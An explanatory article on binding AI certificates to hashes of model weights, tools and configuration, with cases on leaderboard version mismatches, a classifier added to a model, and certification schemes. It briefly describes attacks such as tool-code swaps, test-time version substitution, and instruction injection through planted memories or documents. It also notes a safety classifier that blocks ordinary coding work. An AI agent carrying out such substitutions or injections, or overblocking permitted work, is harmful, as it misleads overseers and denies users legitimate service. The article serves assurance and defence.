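# Tying AI System Certificates to Hashes of the Model, Tools and Configuration

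## What a certificate says and what a hash can show

A certificate for an AI system is a signed statement by an assessor that an identified system met stated requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, so a kettle or a hospital's quality procedures can also be certified. "Approval" is a broader term that includes informal sign-off, as when a bank's security team clears an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) for use by the bank's own staff. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, such as a buyer, a regulator, an insurer or another computer system that checks the certificate before granting access.

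The operator of a software system may have altered it many times since the assessor examined it, without any outward sign to the relying party. This problem rarely arises with a product such as a kettle. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data changes. If the assessor records the hashes of the system's parts, anyone who can read the same parts of the running system can compute the hashes again and check whether they match. A match proves that the data is unchanged, but not that the data is safe or that the assessor's test was any good.

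### What an approval can be about

Some approvals concern the way an organisation works. An auditor who certifies a quality management system checks that the company has procedures for things like finding out what customers need and preventing defects, and that it follows them. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards* (2021) states that the certificate attaches to the management system and "not the organization or its products and services themselves". An AI company that holds one can therefore replace its model and keep the certificate, provided it follows its own procedure for making changes. The standard that a certifier works under can help a reader tell which kind of certificate it is. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifying management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for products.

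Other approvals cover a type of product, so a factory that makes ten thousand identical valves does not send each one to an assessor. Under a 2008 European Union decision that serves as a template for product laws, an independent assessor can examine the technical design, a specimen that represents the planned production, or a combination of the two. The certificate must contain the data needed to identify the approved type. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect compliance, and each one requires an addition to the original certificate. This suits goods that change rarely and whose copies differ little, though the manufacturer must first judge which modifications to report. With AI, a product name or model family tends to serve as the type, and it is much less clear how much two releases can differ and still belong to the same type.

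The narrowest kind of approval covers one exact version. Certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, work this way. According to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes*, a certificate for v1.0 does not cover v1.0.1, although the scheme has a process for extending it. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) also counts the same basic version on a different hardware or software platform as a changed product. Hashes are most useful for approvals of this kind because they let a machine check whether a version is exactly the one approved.

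### The parts of a deployed agent

Specifying the exact version of an AI agent takes some care because an agent in service has parts that usually come from several companies. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on its machines, tool suppliers provide functions the agent can call, and the deployer puts the agent to work for its staff or customers. One company may fill several of these roles.

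| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, stored in large files | Developer; the deployer if it fine-tunes the model or runs its own copy |
| Serving stack | The software and hardware that run the model and turn its weights into outputs | Host |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | Deployer; a developer or host may add its own |
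| Filters | Checks that block or alter certain inputs and outputs | Host or developer for the general ones, deployer for its own |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call, such as searching a database or sending a payment | Tool supplier for the code and description, deployer for the choice of tools |
| Reference documents | Manuals, policies or web pages that the agent consults | Deployer, or an outside publisher when the agent fetches them |
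| Memory | Notes and records the agent keeps between conversations | Deployer for the storage; users and the agent itself for much of the content |

The agent configuration consists of the system prompt, filters, permissions, limits and sampling settings (which control how random each output is).

Who can hash a part of an AI system depends largely on who controls that part. A deployer that rents a model over the internet can hash its own system prompt, but it never holds the weights, so it has to trust the hash that the host or developer reports for them. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model, which a hash of its weights can identify, from the configured agent, which includes the system prompt and granted tools, and from the running process, of which thousands may exist at once. They find that most identity-related weaknesses arise in the configured agent,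 where an attacker can inject instructions or abuse access to tools without changing the model. A certificate that covers only the weights would not address those weaknesses.

Some parts of an agent change too often to be fixed by a hash. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, separates an agent's capabilities (its model, tool definitions and permissions) from its context (the conversation, user instructions and memories). Capabilities change infrequently, and Zhou would require fresh authorisation whenever they do. Context changes with every interaction, so a hash of it would be out of date within seconds. This division is useful, but it exists only in the software around the model. Inside the model, tool definitions and user messages are all tokens (fragments of text), and nothing marks any of them as more authoritative than the others. A bad document or a planted memory can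 therefore steer an agent even if its capabilities are unchanged.

Tools raise a separate difficulty because an agent may not have its full list of them until it runs. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. While the agent is running, its client software sends a server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs. The client passes these definitions to the model, which selects a tool, and the client then sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments filled in.

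Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server's list of tools change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers which support change notices send one to subscribed clients. An agent can therefore gain a tool after its assessment that no assessor has seen, even if nobody at the deployer edited anything.

### Hashes, signatures, manifests and canonical form

SHA-256, a widely used hash algorithm, turns any input into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The output is the same length whether the input is a single word or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the H produces a completely different-looking hash that begins 185f8db3.

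The US standards agency NIST calls its hash algorithms secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that fits a given digest, or hash, or to find two different messages with the same digest. Certificates depend heavily on the difficulty of finding such a pair, because the supplier writes the data that the assessor will hash. A dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless version for the test and a harmful one for customers, then search for variants of the two that share a digest. Against SHA-256, a brute-force search needs about 2^128 attempts (roughly 3 × 10^38), far beyond any computer. Faster practical attacks work only on weakened versions of the algorithm, with at most 35 of its 64 steps.

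A hash algorithm that is considered secure can later be broken. NIST once described the older SHA-1 algorithm as secure in nearly the same words, but in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A certificate should therefore name the hash algorithm next to the hash value.

The assessor adds a digital signature to the certificate because a hash alone does not show who recorded it. The assessor keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of the certificate's text to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Suppose a certificate covers an agent that may issue refunds of up to 100 euros, and a vendor changes the figure to 1,000. The edited text has a different hash, so the check fails. A successful check shows that somebody with the assessor's key signed exactly this text,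 but it does not show whether the text is true.

Signature algorithms also become less secure over time. *Anthropic's Claude AI finds flaws in post-quantum encryption*, by More, reports that unreleased versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped find theoretical weaknesses in ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The article adds that the method needs too much computing power to be a practical threat.

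Since an agent has many parts, the assessor needs a manifest, a list that names each component and gives its hash. A small one might have three lines, for the weights file, the system prompt and the definition of `get_weather`. Hashing the manifest gives a single value for the whole set. If the deployer adds a comma to the system prompt, the hash on that line changes, and so does the hash of the manifest. Someone who finds that the manifest's hash doesn't match can check each line to see which component caused the mismatch. A tool manifest does the same for the tools an agent may call, and records each one's name, description, inputs, outputs and permissions.

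Hashes react to every difference in the data, including differences without meaning. Tool definitions usually travel as JSON, a text format in which the order of named fields does not matter. These two lines describe the same tool:

`{"name": "get_weather", "title": "Weather"}`

`{"title":"Weather","name":"get_weather"}`

Their hashes still differ because the order and spacing differ. A canonical form, which is an agreed way of writing data before hashing it, fixes this. A rule such as "sort the fields alphabetically and leave no spaces between them" rewrites both lines in the second line's compact style, with `name` first, so their hashes match. Zhou applies SHA-256 to a canonical form of the agent's tool list for this reason. MCP also advises servers to return their tools in a stable order, which helps, but servers can ignore this advice, so whoever computes the hash should do the sorting.

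A canonical form must preserve meaningful differences. Spaces between JSON fields have no meaning, but spaces and line breaks inside a description or a system prompt are part of the model's input and can alter its output. If the canonical form removed them, changing them would not change the hash.

### Names, pins and drift

Pinning a component means recording its hash in an approval, so that the approval covers only that exact component. Many approvals record a name instead, which refers to whatever component is listed under it in a directory that someone else maintains.

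Suppose that in March an assessor tests an agent whose configuration file identifies its model by the label "assistant-latest". In May the developer releases a new model and the model's host points the label at it. The agent now runs on weights that the assessor never tested, but the configuration file has not changed, so its hash still matches the one in the certificate. The hash covers the label but not the model it points to. A numbered version is better than "latest", but it still depends on the publisher's promise never to reissue a number with different content.

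Tool names aren't reliable identifiers either. According to Model Context Protocol, two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and server names are not guaranteed to be unique. Content can also change while its address stays the same. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a guide for programmers, treats this as a normal event that client software should expect. Zhou describes an attack that replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version number.

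Nobody can repoint a hash in this way, because its value is computed from the content. But a hash is a poor label for people, so a certificate should include both the name for readers and the hash for the check. The check shows only whether the two hashes match. A corrected spelling mistake and an entirely new model both produce a mismatch, and the hashes don't show which change was larger.

Drift is any difference between the certified system and the deployed one, deliberate or not. A routine security patch and a file swapped by an intruder both count as drift. Pins make drift visible in the parts they cover, and somebody then has to decide whether the difference matters.

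### "Unchanged" and "safe"

A matching hash shows that the model hasn't changed since the test, so any flaw the test missed is still there. The assurance a match gives therefore depends on what the assessor looked for and how. For example, an agent that passed a test for offensive language may match its hash and still leak customer records. The draft of ISO/IEC 15408-1, part of the standard behind the Common Criteria, warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can make the results of an evaluation meaningless, and it advises purchasers to consider that context themselves.

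A system can also become less safe without changing, because attackers learn new methods. Under the Common Criteria rules, extending a certificate to a changed version gives no assurance about vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered after the original certificate date. That requires a new evaluation. Under European Union type approval, the assessor must follow the state of the art and decide whether new knowledge requires further examination of an approved type. A certificate that contains only hashes and a date has no such provision unless the assessor adds one.

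A system can behave differently from one run to the next even when its parts are unchanged and there is no flaw or new attack. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A certificate's test results are better read as evidence of how a system tends to behave than as proof of what it will do next time.

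Also, a hash only detects changes in the data used to compute it. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools, but for closed-source tools only the public description (the name, version and interface) is available. If a supplier rewrites the hidden code without changing the description, the hash stays the same. And someone has to compute the hash from the running system. Copying the certified hash onto a website does not show what a vendor's servers have loaded, so some checks rely on remote attestation, a signed, hardware-backed report of the software on a distant machine.

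## Why an approval of no exact version is weak evidence

Suppose a certificate covers "the Acme refund agent" and gives no version number or hashes. The relying party then has to guess whether the agent in use is the one that the assessor tested. A short calculation with three probabilities shows how much depends on that guess:

- *s* is the chance that the system in use is the one tested.
- *p* is the chance that the tested system has the certified property, such as never paying a refund above 100 euros.
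- *q* is the chance that a changed system has that property.

With probability *s* the system in use is the tested one, and it then has the property with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *s* it is a changed one, and it then has the property with probability *q*. Adding the two cases gives the relying party's confidence in the deployed system:

confidence = *s*·*p* + (1 − *s*)·*q*

In this example with invented figures, the assessor's test was careful enough to make *p* 0.95. Nobody has tested the changed versions, and the relying party puts *q* at 0.6. Each month there is a 10% chance that the vendor changes the agent without announcing it. The agent therefore has a 90% chance of staying unchanged for one month, 81% (0.9 × 0.9) for two months, and about 28% (0.9¹²) for a year. Confidence after a year is 0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.6, or about 0.70.

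| Months since the test | *s* | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The certificate's wording is the same in every row. After a year, about 0.43 of the remaining 0.70 comes from the *q* term, which reflects the relying party's general opinion of changed agents and does not depend on the assessor's work.

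For simplicity, this calculation treats the months as independent, assumes that the vendor never goes back to the tested version, and gives the same *q* to an agent that has changed once and an agent that has changed five times. It also starts *s* at 1, which assumes that the vendor released the version the assessor tested. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but whenever *q* is below *p* and *s* falls with time, confidence falls from *p* towards *q*.

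### What a pin changes

Pinning does not change *p*. If a poor test makes *p* only 0.6, the relying party is only 60% confident even when the hashes match exactly.

Pinning lets the relying party check *s* instead of guessing it. If every relevant part of the running system matches its hash after a year, *s* is close to 1 and confidence returns to 0.95. If any part doesn't match, *s* is 0 and confidence is 0.6.

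The check tells the relying party whether its confidence in an agent should be 0.95 or 0.6, and the relying party can act on that. It doesn't raise confidence on average, because a 28% chance of 0.95 and a 72% chance of 0.6 still average to 0.70. Without pins, a hospital that requires at least 90% confidence in its agents would have to reject every agent with a year-old certificate, including the 28% that are unchanged. Pins would let it keep those and ask for a new assessment of the others.

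### How the tested and deployed systems come to differ

A low *s* can result from three different failures, and a check that catches one of them may miss another.

- The vendor never released the tested version. In this case *s* is low from the first day, and a single comparison at release would reveal the problem.
- The system changed after the test. Here *s* starts high and falls, so the relying party has to repeat the comparison for as long as it uses the system. The change may be in the model, in the filters around it or in a tool that its supplier altered after the approval.
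- Someone substituted another system on purpose. The relying party then needs a check that the person who made the swap cannot fake, and it also has reason to lower *q*.

Serving faults can cause problems even when the weights are correct. In tests by the research group Epoch AI, scores for a single open model varied widely between hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

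### Tested but never released: Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known example of a tested version that differed from the released one comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a leaderboard website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. People use a high rank much as they would use a certificate. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion* as the de facto standard for comparing AI models, with great influence on the press and the industry.

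In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, as "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". Meta had submitted a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to the leaderboard. It scored 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version "for conversationality", which, as AINews points out, is an advantage when people vote on which answer they like better.

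After complaints, the leaderboard added the released version, which ranked 32nd by April 12 (The Decoder, 2025), below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (AINews). The Decoder also notes that the gaps between models' scores are often marginal, so the fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality. But a buyer who chose Maverick for its place near the top was relying on a result for a model they could not download.

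It is not clear that Meta broke a rule. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, had published a policy in March 2024 that limited the public ranking to models that other parties could access. heise online notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta's label included the word "Experimental". In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. They also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for public review and promised to update the rules.

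Much of this was an argument about what a name implies, and a hash would have left less room for that argument. Maverick's weights were public, so anyone could have hashed them. If the leaderboard had listed the hash of the weights it tested, readers could have seen on release day that the public weights were different. Meta could still have reported a false hash, but that would have been a plain false statement rather than a different reading of the policy.

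The leaderboard has since tightened its rules without using hashes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, a provider that wants a score published before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. It must also promise publicly that the model will be available within two weeks. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has been evaluated again. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions.

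A written confirmation raises *s* somewhat, because a provider that signs one has more to lose from a mismatch. It is still only a promise, and the policy does not explain how Arena would detect a mismatch. Arena gives better protection by marking a score as preliminary if it rests on votes from before the release, and keeping the mark until enough people have voted on the public version. Those votes test the released system directly, but this only helps at the start. A provider must keep the model available for at least 30 days, but the policy doesn't require it to keep the model unchanged. The April version also let providers choose a system prompt for the test, so even identical weights might have behaved differently elsewhere.

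Singh and colleagues found another problem, which hashes would not have solved. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before the Llama 4 release, and the site let providers withhold the scores of variants they did not release. Every score contains some luck, so a provider that tests many variants and publishes the best score is partly selecting for luck. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. This lowers *p* because the score overstates the quality of the model that the assessor tested, even if a hash identifies that model exactly.

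Arena disputes the charge of favouritism, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The study discloses that most of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Neither point removes the statistical effect, which arises whenever a provider can pick the best of many scores.

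### Changed after the test: Claude Fable 5

A system can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later after the US government applied export controls to it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The model returned under the same name on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier the company had trained, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable 5 does not.

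Anthropic announced the change publicly, but a June approval of "Claude Fable 5" would still seem to cover the July system, even though the two handle some coding requests differently. A hash of the weights might not have revealed the change, since Anthropic describes a new classifier, not a new model. The hash would have had to cover the classifier and the rule that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

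These parts can greatly change a test result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI scored the June version in two ways on graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second among all models. When Vals AI counted each blocked question as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. The article calls any score taken with the classifiers running "a moving target" because Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

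Arena listed the model in June but seems to have treated the July system as a new one. According to the July 12 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the model's scores on four leaderboards now count only votes from July 1 onwards. The entry gives no reason, but July 1 is the day the model came back. Discarding the older votes left Arena with less data, and it could do this only because it knew the date of the change and had dated its votes.

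Outsiders don't always have such a date. At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards against its use in developing advanced AI, and users could not see when they took effect. Anthropic soon made them visible and apologized. In its statement, which Willison also reproduced, the company explained that invisible safeguards had let it ship quickly with few false positives, but that this had been the wrong tradeoff. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in the year, developers had complained about changes Anthropic quietly made to Claude Code, its programming tool, which they thought made it worse. Someone holding an approval of Claude Code by name could not have told from it that the tool had changed.

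### Substitution on purpose, and why it lowers *q*

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of answering its customers with Anthropic's model, Claude. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports Anthropic's finding that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude, mostly to the Opus model, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then trained its own software on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment. The accusation comes from a competitor, and China's commerce ministry has rejected the broader charge that Chinese companies copy American models in this way on an industrial scale.

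If the account is right, the effect on *q* depends on which property a certificate covers. Users may well have received answers as good as Kimi's or better, so a certificate of answer quality might have lost little of its value as evidence. A certificate stating that only Moonshot handled the users' data would have been false for all of those requests. One user had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras, including some outside Chinese military facilities, which became visible to an American company. A relying party therefore needs a separate *q* for each property.

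The alleged motive for a swap also affects how likely the certified property is to survive it. An ordinary update has no particular connection to that property and usually leaves it unchanged. A certificate holder that swaps systems for gain often does so because the property costs it money, so the substitute is likely to lack it. For example, a host saves on computing if it serves a smaller model than the customer pays for, and a vendor keeps more customers if it loosens a filter that turns some of them away.

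Suppose, again with invented figures, that a changed system keeps the property 90% of the time if nobody gained from the change, but only 30% of the time if the holder made the change for gain. If half of all changes are made for gain and the rest are innocent, *q* is 0.6, as in the first example. If every change is innocent, *q* is 0.9 and confidence after a year is about 0.91. If every change is for gain, *q* is 0.3 and confidence is about 0.48. The real drop would probably be larger, because a holder that profits from changing the system is also more likely to change it, which lowers *s*.

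The relying party can estimate this without accusing anyone, by asking who would save money if the property disappeared and whether customers would notice. Contracts, penalties and the vendor's reputation push *q* back up, but mainly when a swap is likely to be discovered. An approval that names no exact version weakens that deterrent, because a vendor confronted about a different system can reply that the approval covers it too.

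### The objection that most updates are harmless

Many vendors would reply that this is too gloomy. Most updates fix faults or add features, and few of them make a product less safe. This is a reasonable objection, and the formula shows how much it can achieve. It can be rewritten as:

confidence = *p* − (1 − *s*)·(*p* − *q*)

The relying party's confidence falls by the chance of a change multiplied by the gap between *p* and *q*. If *q* is 0.93 and the other figures stay the same, the drop after a year is about 0.014, which few people would notice. If updates tend to strengthen the property, *q* is higher than *p* and confidence rises.

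But *q* may be low even if the vendor is right that most updates are harmless, because *q* describes the system after all the updates it has received. If each update has a 98% chance of leaving the property intact, the chance that none has broken it is about 78% after a year of monthly updates and about 35% after a year of weekly ones. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that no later update repairs the damage, and vendors do repair faults they notice. However, vendors are less likely to notice the loss of a property that nobody has tested since the certificate was issued.

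An update can also improve a system in one respect and make it worse in another. The July version of Fable 5 was harder to misuse for cyberattacks but more likely to block ordinary programming work. Anthropic reports that after a later update to the biology classifier, it blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than at launch. Each change could be sensible and still matter to someone relying on a test of an earlier version.

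Improving one AI system can make another perform worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives a hypothetical hospital example. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores that are distributed differently from those used to validate it, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

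A relying party that wants to assume a high *q* therefore needs evidence for it. The best evidence is a record of how often the property survived earlier updates, which an assessor could build by repeating the test after each one. If 14% of updates broke the property, there would still be about a 5% chance of 20 updates in a row without a failure, so even 20 clean results cannot firmly rule out a failure rate that high. With about 60 clean results, the highest failure rate that remains plausible by the same standard would fall to 5%, provided that future updates resemble past ones.

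To compile a record of test results across versions, someone has to know which version each test covered, so the evidence for leaving a version unpinned depends on identifying versions. An approval that names only a product contains no such record. A certificate for the vendor's management system is some evidence, but weaker than test results, because a company can follow its change procedure and still release a bad update.

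Pinning doesn't stop a vendor from issuing an urgent security patch the same day. A relying party with good evidence that *q* is close to *p* can keep using the system while waiting for a new assessment.

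## Reading what an existing certificate covers

Most relying parties receive a certificate that somebody else designed, often as a logo on a vendor's website. They can't add a hash to it, but they can work out how much it supports by asking four questions:

- What object does it identify? This might be a company, a way of working, a product or one exact version.
- Which date does it apply to? The date of the test matters more than the date of issue, because the system may have changed in between.
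- Which use does it cover? An agent that passed a test of its answers to customers may have had no access to payment tools at the time.
- Who must report changes, and to whom? If nobody has this duty, the relying party may learn of a change only by chance.

Readers cannot answer any of these questions from a logo. They can usually answer the first and third from the scope statement, a short paragraph that describes what the assessor examined, and the fourth from the scheme's rules.

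### A certified way of working: Microsoft 365 Copilot

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. An independent auditor certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, under this standard in March 2025 and again in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, the auditor found no failures to meet the standard in the second audit and suggested no improvements.

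Between the two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option. It also brought a third AI system, Copilot Studio, under the same management system and reorganised its own review process.

These changes did not prevent a new certificate, because the auditor assessed how Microsoft manages AI. The audit covered governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management. For a new model supplier, the relevant question is whether Microsoft followed its own procedure, which includes reviewing security and privacy before integrating the supplier's models. The certificate is evidence that Microsoft has such procedures and follows them, but not that Copilot answers accurately with GPT-5 or keeps one department's files hidden from another.

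The auditor never claimed that a customer's earlier test results still hold, so a hospital that tested Copilot in spring 2025 can't cite the renewed certificate as proof that its results do. Two customers may also be using different models, because administrators can switch third-party models on or off, according to Help Net Security.

A hurried reader could mistake a version number in a scope statement for a model's version. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample statement for an invented company, ABC Corp. The statement names the management system, the company's role as an AI provider, its software platform and "SoA version 2.0 dated October 19, 2024". The SoA, or Statement of Applicability, lists the controls an organisation applies, so the version number refers to that list. The sample refers to the models only as "AI models".

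ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires those bodies to oblige the companies they certify to report major changes to the management system or to the scope of their operations. A new model introduced through the existing procedure does not necessarily count as either.

### A certified agent: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security standard that startups use to show large customers they can be trusted.

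Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. The first step is choosing which agents to assess. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps to close them, and tests the agent with attacks such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads). Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC issues the certificate, according to Schellman's announcement of the partnership (2026). Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), from a company that sells AI security testing, reports that certificates last 12 months and that holders must pass a technical test every quarter to keep them.

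The standard's requirements do not define the tested agent, so in practice the scope of each certificate has to identify it. AIUC attached the release of July 15, 2026 to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC writes there that the standard applies to "identified agentic systems". It proposes that the Board's glossary define an agentic system as the complete system through which one or more agents operate, which may include models, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and human oversight. It adds that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls. The proposed definition is sensible, but it is not one of the standard's requirements.

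In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser criticises the standard for leaving "AI agent" undefined, which he says lets the vendor decide what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but a vendor could choose its most harmless one and still display the certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be wary of a scope as vague as "the agent".

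AIUC-1 largely leaves the handling of changes to the vendor. Under requirement E004, the vendor must document which changes need formal approval, name a person responsible for each, and record the approvals. The suggested list includes the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt, added or removed guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and changes that move evaluation scores by 10% or more. New tools are not on the list, although a new tool might qualify if it changes the workflow or moves the scores enough. Another requirement is to test such changes internally before deployment.

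The standard divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". Three of the "mays" would help to tie a certificate to an exact system:

- cryptographic checksums or signatures that reveal tampering with a model
- monitoring of MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approval
- digital signatures on models, software libraries and other deployed files.

The requirements and controls contain no duty to tell AIUC or customers that an agent has changed. AIUC has separate guidance on scoping and re-certification, so a buyer should check whether that guidance or their own contract adds one. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter about changes than its standard. It recommends that financial institutions record the exact configuration they assessed, and that changes to the model version, tools, permissions, memory or hosting trigger a targeted reassessment.

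Quarterly testing partly offsets this. In the previous section's invented example, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.70 over a year. If each passed retest brings it back to 0.95, it never drops below 0.86.

That only works for properties that the retest covers. AIUC-1 requires outside testing at least every three months for harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, invented facts and unsafe tool calls. The requirement to keep one customer's data from reaching another sets no such interval, though a vendor can add risks to its quarterly tests. The relying party also needs to see the latest result because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens to a certificate when an agent fails a retest.

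### Who profits from an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. Schellman's account of the process suggests another conflict, because AIUC helps a company fix its weaknesses and then tests whether the fixes work.

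AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself, so it has a reason to test them properly. Kvist told Fortune that regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies were already backing away from their voluntary commitments, which leaves insurance as a third way to align incentives.

How much weight this reply deserves depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but designs and prices policies for one. That insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may depend partly on the size of the losses. High losses could therefore reduce AIUC's future income, but they would come out of the insurer's capital, not AIUC's. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to auditors chosen by the developer, because insurers would put their own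 capital behind their risk assessments. AIUC has an incentive to be strict, but it is weaker than that of an insurer with its own capital at risk.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and writes that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment. Its insurance business might also help reduce unreported changes, because claims arise from the agent in use, even if AIUC tested a different version. An insurer therefore has good reason to want to know about updates. A buyer can ask whether the vendor's insurance policy requires the vendor to report them.

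### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the duty to report changes a legal basis. A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU country has designated for this work. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, it examines both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Point 4.6 lists what it must state:

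- the provider's name and address
- the conclusions of the examination
- any conditions for the certificate's validity
- the "data necessary for the identification of the AI system".

Annex VII does not specify what data a certificate must use to identify the AI system. A notified body could list a hash for every component or give a product name and version number. The name alone would be hard to defend, because the certificate and its annexes must also contain the information needed to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control it while in use.

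A notified body that wants to list hashes may be unable to compute the most important one, the hash of the model's weights. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, and only when access is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. In an ordinary assessment, the provider would have to supply this hash, and the notified body would have to trust it.

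The provider must tell the notified body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. As with type approval, the provider first judges which changes to report. This duty requires the provider to tell only the notified body, so a customer may not learn of the change. The notified body also periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system during these audits, but Annex VII sets no interval for them.

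These duties matter because a certificate can last for years. Holistic AI's *Article 44* gives the maximum as five years for AI systems under Annex I of the Act, which lists product laws such as those on medical devices and lifts, and four years for those under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and exam marking. The notified body can extend either period after a reassessment. At the 10% monthly rate of change in the earlier example, a system has less than a 1% chance of still being the tested version after four years. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

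Many high-risk systems will never have such a certificate. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance without a notified body. But providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless they have fully applied recognised EU standards or specifications. A system covered by Annex I follows the assessment procedure of its own product law, which may involve an outside assessor.

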